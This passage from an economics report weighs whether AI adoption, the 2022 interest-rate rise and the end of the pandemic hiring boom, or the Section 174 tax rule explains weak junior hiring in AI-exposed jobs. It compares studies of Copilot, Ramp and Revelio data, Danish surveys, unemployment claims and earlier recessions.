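In three of the 11 months that the researchers checked before adoption, the headcount of heavy users already differed significantly from that of the comparison group. Chance alone would produce about one such month in 20. In the information sector, which includes many software companies, the gain was 13.4 per cent and none of the earlier months showed such a difference, but no other sector had a statistically significant gain.

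The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. At $34 a month for each employee, a company of 27 people pays about $11,000 a year for AI. A 10.2 per cent increase in staff would add almost three people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. Cheap tools can make expansion more profitable, but a company that can afford $340,000 in extra salaries probably has other reasons to grow.

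Kharazian answers the objection that AI adopters were already growing faster by saying, in HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, that their growth accelerates after adoption even relative to companies that had been growing at similar rates. But funding could still explain the acceleration, as when a start-up raises money and uses it both to grow faster and to adopt AI.

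Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject. Two of the three researchers work there and the third works at Revelio. The researchers still published the results that weaken their case, including the months that failed the check. Their advice that young people choose employers that use AI goes further than the evidence supports.

### Two studies of the same coding tool

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) combined LinkedIn employment data with licence records for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Companies that bought Copilot were about 3 to 5 per cent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar companies that did not, mainly because of entry-level hires.

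In *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with Carpanelli, Amor says the study covered about 26,000 companies from 2018 to 2024. The monthly likelihood of hiring entry-level engineers was 6.6 per cent higher. This measures only whether a company hired any, so one that cut its intake from ten juniors a month to two would show no change.

All four researchers come from LinkedIn or GitHub, and Microsoft owns both companies as well as Copilot. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters were "not a random sample" and that the hiring result needed re-examining now that AI agents can complete whole tasks.

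Raymond and Dillon (2026) addressed selection in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,425 companies that already used GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing code, between January 2021 and June 2025. The companies had 8,292 employees on average. In a simple comparison, companies that had bought Copilot had 1.8 per cent more software engineers, a result much like Baird's. But those companies had been adding engineers before they bought it.

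Each company's GitHub contract had a review date set before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023. GitHub could use the review to sell Copilot, so companies with early review dates tended to get it sooner. A company's review date should have little to do with its hiring plans, so comparing companies by review date is much more convincing than comparing them by when they chose to buy.

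Within 12 months, a review raised the share of companies with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8 per cent. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the roughly one company in five that bought it because of the review. The effect on those companies is therefore

−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45,

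which corresponds to 36 per cent less technical hiring. For junior software engineers, Raymond and Dillon estimate a fall of 45 per cent.

Both estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range of 3 to 65 per cent for all technical hiring and 1 to 85 per cent for junior software engineers. The researchers found no detectable change in the number of technical staff after 12 months. At the sample's overall hiring rate of about 2.5 per cent a month, a 36 per cent cut lasting a year would leave a company with about 10 per cent fewer technical staff. The effect may have built up slowly, or the true figure may be well below 36 per cent.

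The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Hiring did not change for accountants and financial analysts, whose work is exposed to AI but not to Copilot, or for junior staff in systems and infrastructure, who write less code. If companies had cut hiring to pay for Copilot, they would have had no particular reason to exempt those jobs. A fall limited to people who write code looks much more like automation. Dillon works at Microsoft, so any commercial bias would presumably have favoured the opposite finding.

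### Does adoption explain the fall in junior jobs?

Two other studies ask whether companies that adopt AI account for the weakness in junior employment more broadly. They reach different answers.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used Revelio's records for 281,111 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work, and they used a language model to separate these advertisements from those that only mentioned AI. Only 10,433 companies qualified, and they had an average of 546 employees.

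Six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at these companies had fallen by about 9 per cent relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned the data by the date of each company's first such advertisement, junior employment was 8 per cent lower after two years, and there was no sign of a decline beforehand. These companies hired fewer juniors but did not lose them any faster. The fall was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI.

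The 9 per cent figure has a timing problem. The fall began in early 2023, when only about 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that executives hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve. The companies that later recruited AI specialists may also have already been moving towards experienced staff, as their senior employment had been growing faster than other companies' since 2015. The comparison by advertisement date is less vulnerable to this objection, although a company may start using AI long before it advertises for a specialist.

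Chip purchases probably don't explain the decline in entry-level hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger left out roughly the 800 largest companies, a group that probably includes the hyperscalers, and found a similar decline when they included them.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey in Denmark to official employment records up to December 2024. The survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. Employers counted as adopters if they encouraged staff to use AI chatbots.

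Young people's employment in exposed occupations had weakened in Denmark, as it had in the American ADP payroll records, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between these workplaces in hiring or departures among early-career workers. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings and recorded hours.

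This counts somewhat against the automation explanation, because workplaces that use AI more should be the first to need fewer juniors. But the two groups did not differ very sharply. Even at workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work, although only 7 per cent used them daily. The comparison would also miss any cut in junior hiring that employers everywhere made because they expected AI to improve. The data end before AI agents became common, so they can't show what happened in 2025 and 2026.

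Danish employers that encouraged chatbot use may also have had little reason to hire less, since 85 per cent of chatbot users said they used the time they saved to do other tasks.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Companies | Definition of adoption | Comparison group | Result for junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy users with 27 staff on average | Three months of AI payments | Later heavy users | 12% more staff |
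| Baird and colleagues | About 26,000, including non-adopters | Copilot licences | Similar non-adopters | 6.6% higher monthly likelihood of hiring |
| Raymond and Dillon | 5,425, with 8,292 staff on average | Copilot purchase prompted by a contract review | Companies with later reviews | 45% less hiring of software engineers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Adopters with 546 staff on average | Advertisement for an AI integration job | Companies with no such advertisement | 8–9% fewer staff |
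| Humlum and Vestergaard | 7,000 Danish workplaces | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that do not | No difference |

Kharazian, Raymond and Hosseini all used Revelio's data and counted employees in the same two lowest grades as junior, so the definition of a junior employee does not explain why the results of the American studies differ.

Company size probably explains some of it. A start-up with 27 people often has more product ideas than its engineers can build. If AI makes software cheaper to write, the start-up may hire more, which is the high-η case in the earlier model of automation. A bank with 8,000 employees will not gain many customers from cheaper internal software, so it is more likely to employ fewer programmers. The executive survey fits this pattern, since large companies expected AI to reduce their headcount and small ones expected slight growth.

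Selection could explain the rest, and it can bias the results in either direction. Start-ups buy AI tools when they have money to hire, which makes AI appear to increase employment. Companies that advertise for AI specialists may already prefer experienced people, so AI can appear to reduce junior hiring even if it has no effect. Only Raymond and Dillon relied on differences in timing that companies did not choose, so their finding deserves the most weight on whether AI reduces junior hiring at large companies. It provides little evidence about start-ups, and its margin of error is too wide to show how many jobs are affected.

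The studies also cover different stages of AI's development. The Danish records end in 2024, Hosseini and Lichtinger's in early 2025 and Raymond and Dillon's in June 2025. Even Ramp's data stop in February 2026, so none of the five can show how the latest agents have affected hiring.

### Are AI bills cutting into hiring budgets?

There is no good evidence yet that AI usage fees are reducing hiring by taking money from payroll. None of these studies examined companies' hiring budgets directly. The Ramp study comes closest, because it recorded what companies paid for AI, and it found higher bills at companies that were adding staff.

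An earlier study by Stevens, which Kharazian and colleagues summarise, found that payments for AI replaced some payments for labour. Companies that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI.

Each extra dollar the companies spent on AI coincided with a cut of about $33 in freelance spending. Budget competition is hard to reconcile with that ratio, because if AI bills had used up the money for freelancers, the cut would have been about a dollar. Either AI did the work for much less money, or the companies needed fewer freelancers for other reasons.

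Some companies describe a direct trade-off between jobs and AI spending. Atlassian said its job cuts would help fund investment in AI. But a software company's AI budget can include the cost of AI in the products it sells, so the statement isn't clear evidence that the AI tools its own employees use were displacing staff.

Usage fees could take up more of the money available for payroll as companies give AI agents longer tasks. Unlike a subscription, which limits the cost of each user, these fees rise with every task. If 50 engineers each ran up $1,500 in fees a month, their employer would pay $900,000 a year, as much as it would pay six junior engineers at $150,000 each. A company with a fixed engineering budget might then leave junior posts unfilled even if AI could not do the work.

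A sudden rise in AI prices would help show whether companies hire fewer junior staff because AI replaces them or because AI fees use up money for salaries. A company that had been using AI in place of junior staff would have a reason to hire more of them. A company that paid AI fees and salaries from the same fixed budget, and could not easily use less AI, would hire fewer.

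## The 2022 interest-rate rise and the end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies may have cut back on entry-level workers for reasons unrelated to AI. They hired unusually fast during the pandemic, interest rates then rose steeply, and hiring was already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This account explains the weak hiring of 2022 and 2023 well, but it explains later years less well, because the position of young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept worsening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

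### The boom and its end

Microsoft's staff grew by 22 per cent in the year to June 2022, and Block's more than tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022. According to SignalFire's figures, hiring at 12 large technology companies rose from an index level of 100 in 2019 to 163 in 2022 and has since dropped to 75. About 63 of the 88 points of decline reversed the boom, and the other 25 took hiring below its 2019 level.

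A company that has hired too many people may hire less than usual for a while, even if its business is healthy. Suppose it wants 100,000 employees, has 110,000, and loses 10,000 a year to resignation and retirement. It can reach its target without layoffs by hiring nobody for a year, but that year's graduates will find no openings there. After that, it should go back to replacing the people who leave. Overhiring in 2021 and 2022 is therefore a better explanation for a shortage of graduate jobs in 2023 than in 2026.

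Some technology companies were already laying people off before ChatGPT was released. Snap cut about a fifth of its staff in August 2022. Stripe laid off 14 per cent of its staff on 3 November, and its founders told employees that they had hired too many people and also mentioned higher interest rates. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs six days later.

The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Its main policy rate went from almost zero to over 4 per cent by the end of the year, and to over 5 per cent in 2023.

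### Why rates matter most when profits are far away

Higher rates reduce the value today of money that arrives later, and the reduction grows with the wait. At an interest rate *r*, a profit *C* that arrives in *n* years is worth

*C* / (1 + *r*)^*n*

today. Ten-year US government bonds paid about 1.5 per cent at the start of 2022 and almost 4 per cent at the end. If *r* rises from 1.5 to 4 per cent, $100 million due next year loses about 2 per cent of its present value, falling from $98.5 million to $96.2 million. The same sum due in ten years loses 22 per cent, falling from $86 million to $68 million.

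A start-up that expects its profits in the 2030s can therefore lose a fifth of its value even though its business has not changed. It then raises less money from selling shares and has less to spend on staff. Hiring a beginner is also an investment that pays off late. In the earlier trainee example, a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 7 per cent was enough to make the hire unprofitable.

This argument is weaker for the largest technology companies. Alphabet had ample cash in 2022 and did not need to borrow to hire graduates. Higher rates may still have affected it indirectly, by lowering its share price or by leaving start-ups with less money for advertising and cloud computing. But if higher rates reduced hiring mainly by leaving companies short of money, start-ups should have cut hiring much more than the largest companies did, and SignalFire's figures don't show that.

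### Beginners depend on new hiring

A hiring freeze hurts people without jobs most, because people with jobs can stay where they are. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses an imaginary profession to show how large the effect can be. The profession employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls by 25 per cent, while every other age group stays the same size.

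A hiring freeze that applies to all ages can look, in age statistics, like a decision to stop employing the young. In a profession with 100 workers at each age, a freeze would reduce the number aged 22 to 25 from 400 to 300 within a year, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The number aged 26 to 29 would stay at 400, because the former 25-year-olds would replace those who turned 30.

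The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI had fallen mainly because fewer moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate, rather than because of layoffs. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* concludes that young workers' outcomes depend mainly on the business cycle.

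The St. Louis Fed still attributes about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to CIO Dive. On this account, AI harms beginners by raising the skills employers ask for, even if employers don't automate entry-level work or cut their staffing budgets.

### Job advertisements fell from spring 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that the rise in interest rates is the most plausible explanation for young workers' difficulties. They used 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

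They also doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff as quickly as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues implies. Almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not offer a business version of ChatGPT with security guarantees until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large American businesses even planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

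This is a good argument against automation as the cause of the early decline, but it is much less relevant to 2025 and 2026, when AI agents could complete long programming tasks. Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to the first version of the payroll study, from August 2025, so they could not have examined the latest year. Their employer sells AI and so has an interest in the conclusion, although others have found the same timing in the job advertisements.

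*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found an even earlier start. It compares occupations by how much people actually use AI to automate their tasks. Job postings for the more exposed occupations began falling behind those for less exposed ones before 2022. The gap did not clearly widen faster after ChatGPT's release, and it stopped widening after 2023, whereas an effect of AI should have grown as the tools improved.

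A start before 2022 also counts against the interest-rate explanation, because rates had not yet risen. The gap may have opened then partly because restaurants, shops and other employers with little AI exposure were reopening in 2021 and advertising heavily.

Both teams found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. That fits a general hiring slump, which would hurt young workers for the reason illustrated by the imaginary profession. But advertisements show only what employers ask for, so they don't capture the shift SignalFire found, in which experienced people fill junior roles.

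A third study of Lightcast data, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), dates the shift in hiring away from exposed jobs later, to after the third quarter of 2023. The researchers used a language model to analyze the tasks in 9.4 million advertisements instead of assigning each occupation a fixed score. They attribute about half of the fall in average exposure that followed to the shift in hiring, and two-fifths to employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs.

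The studies may disagree less than the dates suggest. Wang and colleagues also report that the average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022 and then fell through 2023. The share of hiring in exposed jobs could have fallen from its peak for a year or more before dropping below its starting level.

### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

Unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines this risk as the probability that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming unemployment benefits. It estimates the risk, which job advertisements don't show, from monthly unemployment insurance records for January 2015 to October 2025.

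For computer and mathematical workers, the most exposed group, the risk rose from an average of 2.4 per cent in 2022 to 4.6 per cent in 2023–25. For construction workers, the least exposed, it rose only from 8.4 to 8.8 per cent. In most of the exposed groups, the risk returned to about its pre-pandemic level or stayed below it, but for computer and mathematical workers it exceeded the pre-pandemic level of 3.8 per cent. A return to normal therefore doesn't fully explain their increase, though the additional cause could as easily be higher interest rates or the end of the hiring boom as AI.

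The exact month of the turn is uncertain. Frank and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find when unemployment risk changed, and it identified April 2022 for all five exposure groups. But the procedure required changes to be at least 12 months apart, and for the most exposed group it found one every April from 2020 to 2023, the closest spacing possible. The April 2022 date may partly reflect the 12-month minimum.

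The records also cover Silicon Valley poorly. California reported no claimants in computer and mathematical occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025. Excluding the state does not change the national result, but that result then comes mostly from places with fewer large technology companies. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, was one of the few states where unemployment risk in computer occupations rose after ChatGPT's release.

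New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues studied them separately, using a database of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs.

If the class of 2022 took 5 per cent of all new first jobs in a month but only 4 per cent of the exposed ones, its gap would be −20 per cent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than those of 2013 to 2020, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These two classes had no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs, but they did have one in well-paid jobs in general, so the problem was not specific to work that AI can do.

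These data are much better for dating the start of graduates' difficulties than for explaining what happened later. The job records end in December 2024. Frank and colleagues also qualified their finding that recent graduates who took exposed jobs had searched longer than their peers, because that pattern disappeared when they gave every class the same length of time to find work.

### Can the data separate interest rates from ChatGPT?

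Frank and colleagues then asked whether interest rates could account for the rise in unemployment risk. Exposed occupations normally have much less unemployment than unexposed ones. In one of their models, the ratio of unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation to that in an unexposed one is

10^(−0.467 + 0.075*r*),

where *r* is the Federal Reserve's policy rate in per cent. At a rate of zero the ratio is 0.34, so exposed workers' risk is 66 per cent lower. At 5 per cent the ratio is 0.81, so their advantage shrinks to 19 per cent.

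The extra effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT appeared large and highly significant when the model left out this link with interest rates, but it added almost no explanatory power once the link was included. A researcher who compared exposed jobs before and after November 2022 without accounting for interest rates would therefore have attributed to ChatGPT a change that the rate rise could explain equally well.

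Interest rates could also be blamed wrongly. The policy rate had been above 3 per cent for only two months when ChatGPT was released, so high rates and modern AI arrived almost together and the model can barely separate their effects. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that interest rates were the cause. They list the end of the hiring boom, remote work and a 2022 tax change as other candidates.

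### The reply from payroll records

At the suggestion of Iscenko and Curto Millet, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation. They used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates to compare occupations that had similar sensitivity but differed in their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After accounting for interest rates, the gap was 17.8 points. In the larger set of companies that they could follow only from 2021, the same adjustment narrowed the gap from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

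These numbers make the test look stronger than it is. The sensitivity estimates come from changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. By this measure, construction is very sensitive to rates and AI-exposed office work is less sensitive than average. If the measure misses what happened to software companies in 2022, when investors began to value distant profits less, controlling for the measure can't remove that effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also notes that the estimates are less detailed than those of AI exposure and do not separate workers by age.

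Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same underlying research for the opposite conclusion, because it found that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more when monetary policy tightens. They also note that about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The dispute is over whether those industries were the most sensitive to rates in 2022, and an estimate based on earlier decades can't settle it.

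Using government records of new hires, Tucker estimated that changes in monetary policy up to 2023 may explain as much as a quarter of young workers' relative employment losses by mid-2025. Those policy changes do not explain why hiring in the most exposed industries fell so suddenly.

### How much of the fall undid the pandemic boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the employment of young workers in exposed jobs with that in the least exposed jobs. Relative employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. It was back at that level by November 2022, when a return to normal should have ended, but it kept falling for more than three years.

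This is good evidence against a simple reversal of the pandemic's effects, but a poor measure of overhiring at technology companies. The peak came in mid-2020, when lockdowns closed workplaces that employ many people in unexposed jobs while office staff worked from home. Technology hiring peaked two years later. In November 2022 Meta and its rivals had only begun to reverse their hiring boom, so some of the remaining 17 points could still be due to overhiring. Overhiring can't account for much of the gap across the whole sample, because leaving out technology companies reduces it only slightly.

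A single drop in hiring in 2022 could also explain much of the continued widening of the payroll gap, provided that hiring never recovered. If the imaginary profession, which normally takes on 100 people aged 22 every year, permanently cuts its intake to 80, its employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls from 400 to 320 over four years, losing 5 per cent of the original total each year. The payroll gap has been widening for less than four years.

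If interest rates were the only cause, hiring of beginners should have recovered at least partly after rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. A lasting change, such as automation, remote work or a permanent preference for experienced staff, would better explain a prolonged decline. High rates may have started the decline, with other causes prolonging it.

### The same comparison in two earlier slumps

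If ordinary downturns hurt young people in the same jobs, the recent pattern is not in itself a sign of AI. To test this, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44 in the same way across three periods. They used the same kind of government records as Tucker, for the 21 states with data since before the 2001 recession. They defined exposed industries as the fifth of industries whose occupations AI could affect most, and used the same list for all three periods.

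| Change in employment | 2001 slump (2000 to early 2004) | 2008–09 slump (2007 to early 2011) | Recent period (2021–22 to late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Combined comparison (logarithms) | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

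The last row combines the four changes above it. In the recent period, for every 100 young people in exposed industries at the start there were 87 at the end, compared with 109 in other industries. Young employment in exposed industries therefore fell by about 20 per cent relative to other industries. But exposed industries also did worse for older workers, with 102 left for every 100, compared with 107 elsewhere, a relative fall of about 5 per cent. Removing that part leaves a loss of about 16 per cent that is specific to the young, which is −0.178 in logarithms. (The payroll estimate of 17.8 points is a different measure, and the similarity is a coincidence.)

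The loss was about as large in the two earlier slumps, before generative AI existed. Young workers in these industries seem to be vulnerable in any downturn, perhaps because banks, software companies and consultancies respond by hiring fewer graduates. A gap of this size therefore need not be due to AI.

In both earlier slumps, however, exposed industries also lost older workers. In the recent period their older workforce grew by 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. There was also no recession, and employment grew in the rest of the economy. Companies usually turn away beginners when business is bad for everyone, but this time they did so while keeping their experienced staff.

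Automation of junior work would produce that pattern, but so would a long period of little hiring or firing, which several economists attribute to higher rates and earlier overhiring. Budget competition fits the pattern less well, because these industries include thousands of companies that buy no AI chips.

### Why the comparison cannot identify a cause

Meng and Chen did not test whether the three totals are equal, and each has a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.09, so the true losses could be quite different. Even identical totals would not prove a common cause. The 2001 slump followed the collapse of internet companies and the 2008–09 slump began in finance, so exposed industries had problems of their own in both. Automation could now be causing a loss of the same size through a different mechanism.

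The recent loss is clearly outside the normal range. In 30 overlapping periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, the same comparison almost always gave a result between −0.08 and +0.08. Whether AI exposure sets these industries apart is less clear. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among all industries, a result as large as the real one appeared about 0.2 per cent of the time, but this rose to 12 per cent when they shuffled the labels only within broad sectors. Much of the loss may therefore come from the sectors that exposed industries belong to, whatever made those sectors stop hiring young people.

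Their own test was too weak to rule out interest rates as a cause. They ranked industries by how employment had responded to monetary policy between 2000 and 2019. After the 2022 rate rise, the industries ranked most sensitive did only slightly worse than the rest, so the ranking barely predicts which industries suffer from higher rates. The records also don't show which companies used AI, why people left their jobs or whether employers chose not to replace them.

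Meng and Chen's results from the monthly household survey point to a later start. Compared with the first ten months of 2022, young workers' loss in exposed occupations averaged 2 per cent up to June 2025, then 12 per cent from July 2025 to September 2026. A shock from 2022 does not easily explain such a late fall, but better AI agents or tighter budgets might. However, the survey contains few young workers in each occupation. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the later loss shrank to 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

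## The tax rule on software salaries, 2022 to 2025

From 2022 to 2024, US tax law treated a programmer's salary less generously than a server. A company that bought a server in 2022 could deduct the full price from that year's taxable profit, but only a tenth of what it paid American staff to write software. This gave companies a reason unrelated to AI to prefer equipment to engineers. The rule probably made small companies and those short of cash cut their research. But it added only about 2 per cent to the cost of a developer for a company that could borrow easily, and junior hiring did not recover after Congress reversed the rule in July 2025.

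### How the rule worked

Section 174 of the US tax code governs deductions for research costs. Until 2022, companies could deduct these costs in full in the year they paid them. The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act ended this. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), companies then had to spread the deductions over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad, starting from the middle of the tax year. In the first year, they could therefore deduct only 10 per cent of domestic costs and about 3 per cent of foreign costs.

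The rule covered ordinary programming as well as laboratory science because the law counts any spending on developing software as research (text reproduced in FindLaw, *Internal Revenue Code § 174. Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*, 2024). A company that abandoned a project still had to wait to take the remaining deductions.

Few people expected the rule to take effect. Rebecca Lester, an accounting professor at Stanford, says Congress included it "simply to make the math work", because the 2017 law cut other taxes so much. The House of Representatives voted for repeal in January 2024, but the Senate rejected the bill that July, according to *American innovation got slammed by the “temporary” end of a key tax*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

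Suppose a profitable company paid American developers $1 million in 2022. It could deduct $100,000 that year, so its taxable income was $900,000 higher than under the old rule. At the corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, it owed an extra $189,000. Later deductions would lower its tax by $42,000 in each of the next four years and $21,000 in the year after that, for a total of $189,000.

The company eventually gets all its money back, so it loses only from the delay. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the later savings are worth about $165,400 in 2022, and the delay costs the company $23,600, or 2.4 per cent of the salaries. At 1.5 per cent, roughly what ten-year government bonds paid at the start of 2022, the delay would cost less than $8,000. Interest rates rose just as the rule took effect, which made it more expensive.

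Most companies pay developers every year, so the delays in their deductions overlap. For a company that spends $1 million a year on American developers, the table shows its tax alongside what it would have owed under immediate deduction.

| Tax year | Deduction | Change in taxable income | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $100,000 | +$900,000 | +$189,000 |
| 2023 | $300,000 | +$700,000 | +$147,000 |
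| 2024 | $500,000 | +$500,000 | +$105,000 |
| 2025 | $3,100,000 | −$2,100,000 | −$441,000 |

The last row reflects the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, which restored immediate deduction of domestic research costs for tax years beginning after 2024. Companies could deduct their remaining costs from 2022–24 either at once, as in the table, or over two years. Businesses with average annual revenue of up to $31 million could instead amend their earlier tax returns, as the IRS explains. Foreign research costs still had to be deducted over 15 years.

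Over three years, the company in the table in effect lent the government $441,000 without interest. At 5 per cent, the loan cost the company about $43,000, or 1.4 per cent of the salaries. But in 2023 its managers could not have known that Congress would return the money so soon.

### Why small companies suffered more

A company with little cash could fail while waiting for its deductions. Suppose a software company had revenue of $5 million and spent all of it on 25 developers, who cost $200,000 each. It made no profit, but under the rule its taxable income in the first year was $4.5 million and it owed $945,000 in tax. If it couldn't borrow the money, it would have had to dismiss about five developers to pay the bill, even if all of them were worth employing.

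A start-up with heavy losses could owe much less. With $1 million of revenue and the same $5 million payroll, it would pay tax on $500,000, or $105,000, which is small next to its $4 million loss. With revenue below $500,000, it would owe nothing. The rule could still raise its taxes later, because it shrank the losses a company could set against future profits. The law firm Fenwick notes in *House Reconciliation Bill Would Restore Expensing for Domestic R&D Prospectively* that companies could use past losses against only 80 per cent of taxable income, so a company with large losses could owe tax as soon as it made a profit.

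Loss-making companies also had less to lose from the rule, because they were already slow to benefit from research deductions. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, used confidential tax returns from 2012 to 2016 and found that young, small companies with losses gained 23 cents in tax benefits per dollar of research, compared with 36 cents for the average company. The worst-hit companies were therefore probably small firms that roughly broke even and paid developers out of revenue, rather than start-ups living on investors' money.

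Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that many small software companies learned of the rule only when they got unexpectedly large tax bills in 2023. The House Ways and Means Committee's *How IRS Section 174 Threatens America's Most Innovative Small Business* (2023) collects similar stories from research companies. The committee uses them to argue against the rule, so they are good evidence that some companies suffered badly, but not of how many did.

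A hyperscaler could pay a far larger tax bill much more easily. If it spent $30 billion a year on domestic research, it would owe an extra $5.7 billion in the first year, about one-eleventh of what Alphabet spent on buying back shares in 2024.

### Did the tax code favour servers over engineers?

While developers' salaries were on the slow schedule, companies could immediately deduct 100 per cent of the price of a server in 2022, 80 per cent in 2023, 60 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent at the start of 2025. The July 2025 law restored the full deduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The full deduction applies to equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

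The table compares $1 million of servers with $1 million of American developers' pay. The server percentages include the first year's share of the remaining price under the ordinary five-year schedule for computers. The last column counts all later deductions, discounted at 5 per cent a year, under the rules in force at the time.

| Year of spending | Servers deductible in first year | Salaries deductible in first year | First-year tax advantage of servers | Advantage after later deductions |
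|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100% | 10% | $189,000 | $23,600 |
| 2023 | 84% | 10% | $155,400 | $20,200 |
| 2024 | 68% | 10% | $121,800 | $16,800 |
| 2025, from 20 January | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Deduction rules therefore favoured servers over software salaries. For spending in 2022 and 2023, the advantage was 16 to 19 per cent of the price in the first year, but only about 2 per cent once later deductions are counted. A company that could borrow at 5 per cent would care mainly about the 2 per cent, and would be unlikely to replace an engineer with servers for that unless the two were already almost equally attractive.

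Even this small advantage disappeared for work that qualified for the separate research tax credit. In *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the Congressional Research Service puts the credit's average value at 8.2 per cent of additional research spending, or $82,000 on $1 million. Equipment gets no comparable credit. The 2017 law also made the research credit more generous, which offset 44 per cent of the harm from slower deductions. Some programming counted as research under section 174 but did not qualify for the credit, so servers kept their advantage over those salaries.

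The timing also makes tax an unlikely reason for the chip boom. The tax advantage of servers over salaries was greatest in 2022 and shrank over the next two years. Chip spending rose most steeply in 2025 and 2026, when companies could immediately deduct both servers and domestic salaries.

### What happened to research spending

The best evidence on how companies responded comes from comparing those whose tax years start at different times. The rule applied to tax years that began in 2022, so it took effect in January 2022 for a company with a December year-end, but not until that October for one with a September year-end. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares companies with December year-ends to those whose years ended in September, October or November. It covers 1,011 US public companies from 2019 to 2022 and weights the two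 groups to make them similar in size, profitability and other respects.

The December companies' cash taxes rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 20 per cent of profit. Their research spending fell by 4.5 per cent relative to the other group. The fall was 11.6 per cent among the most research-intensive third, and 14 per cent among companies whose operations had used more cash than they brought in the year before.

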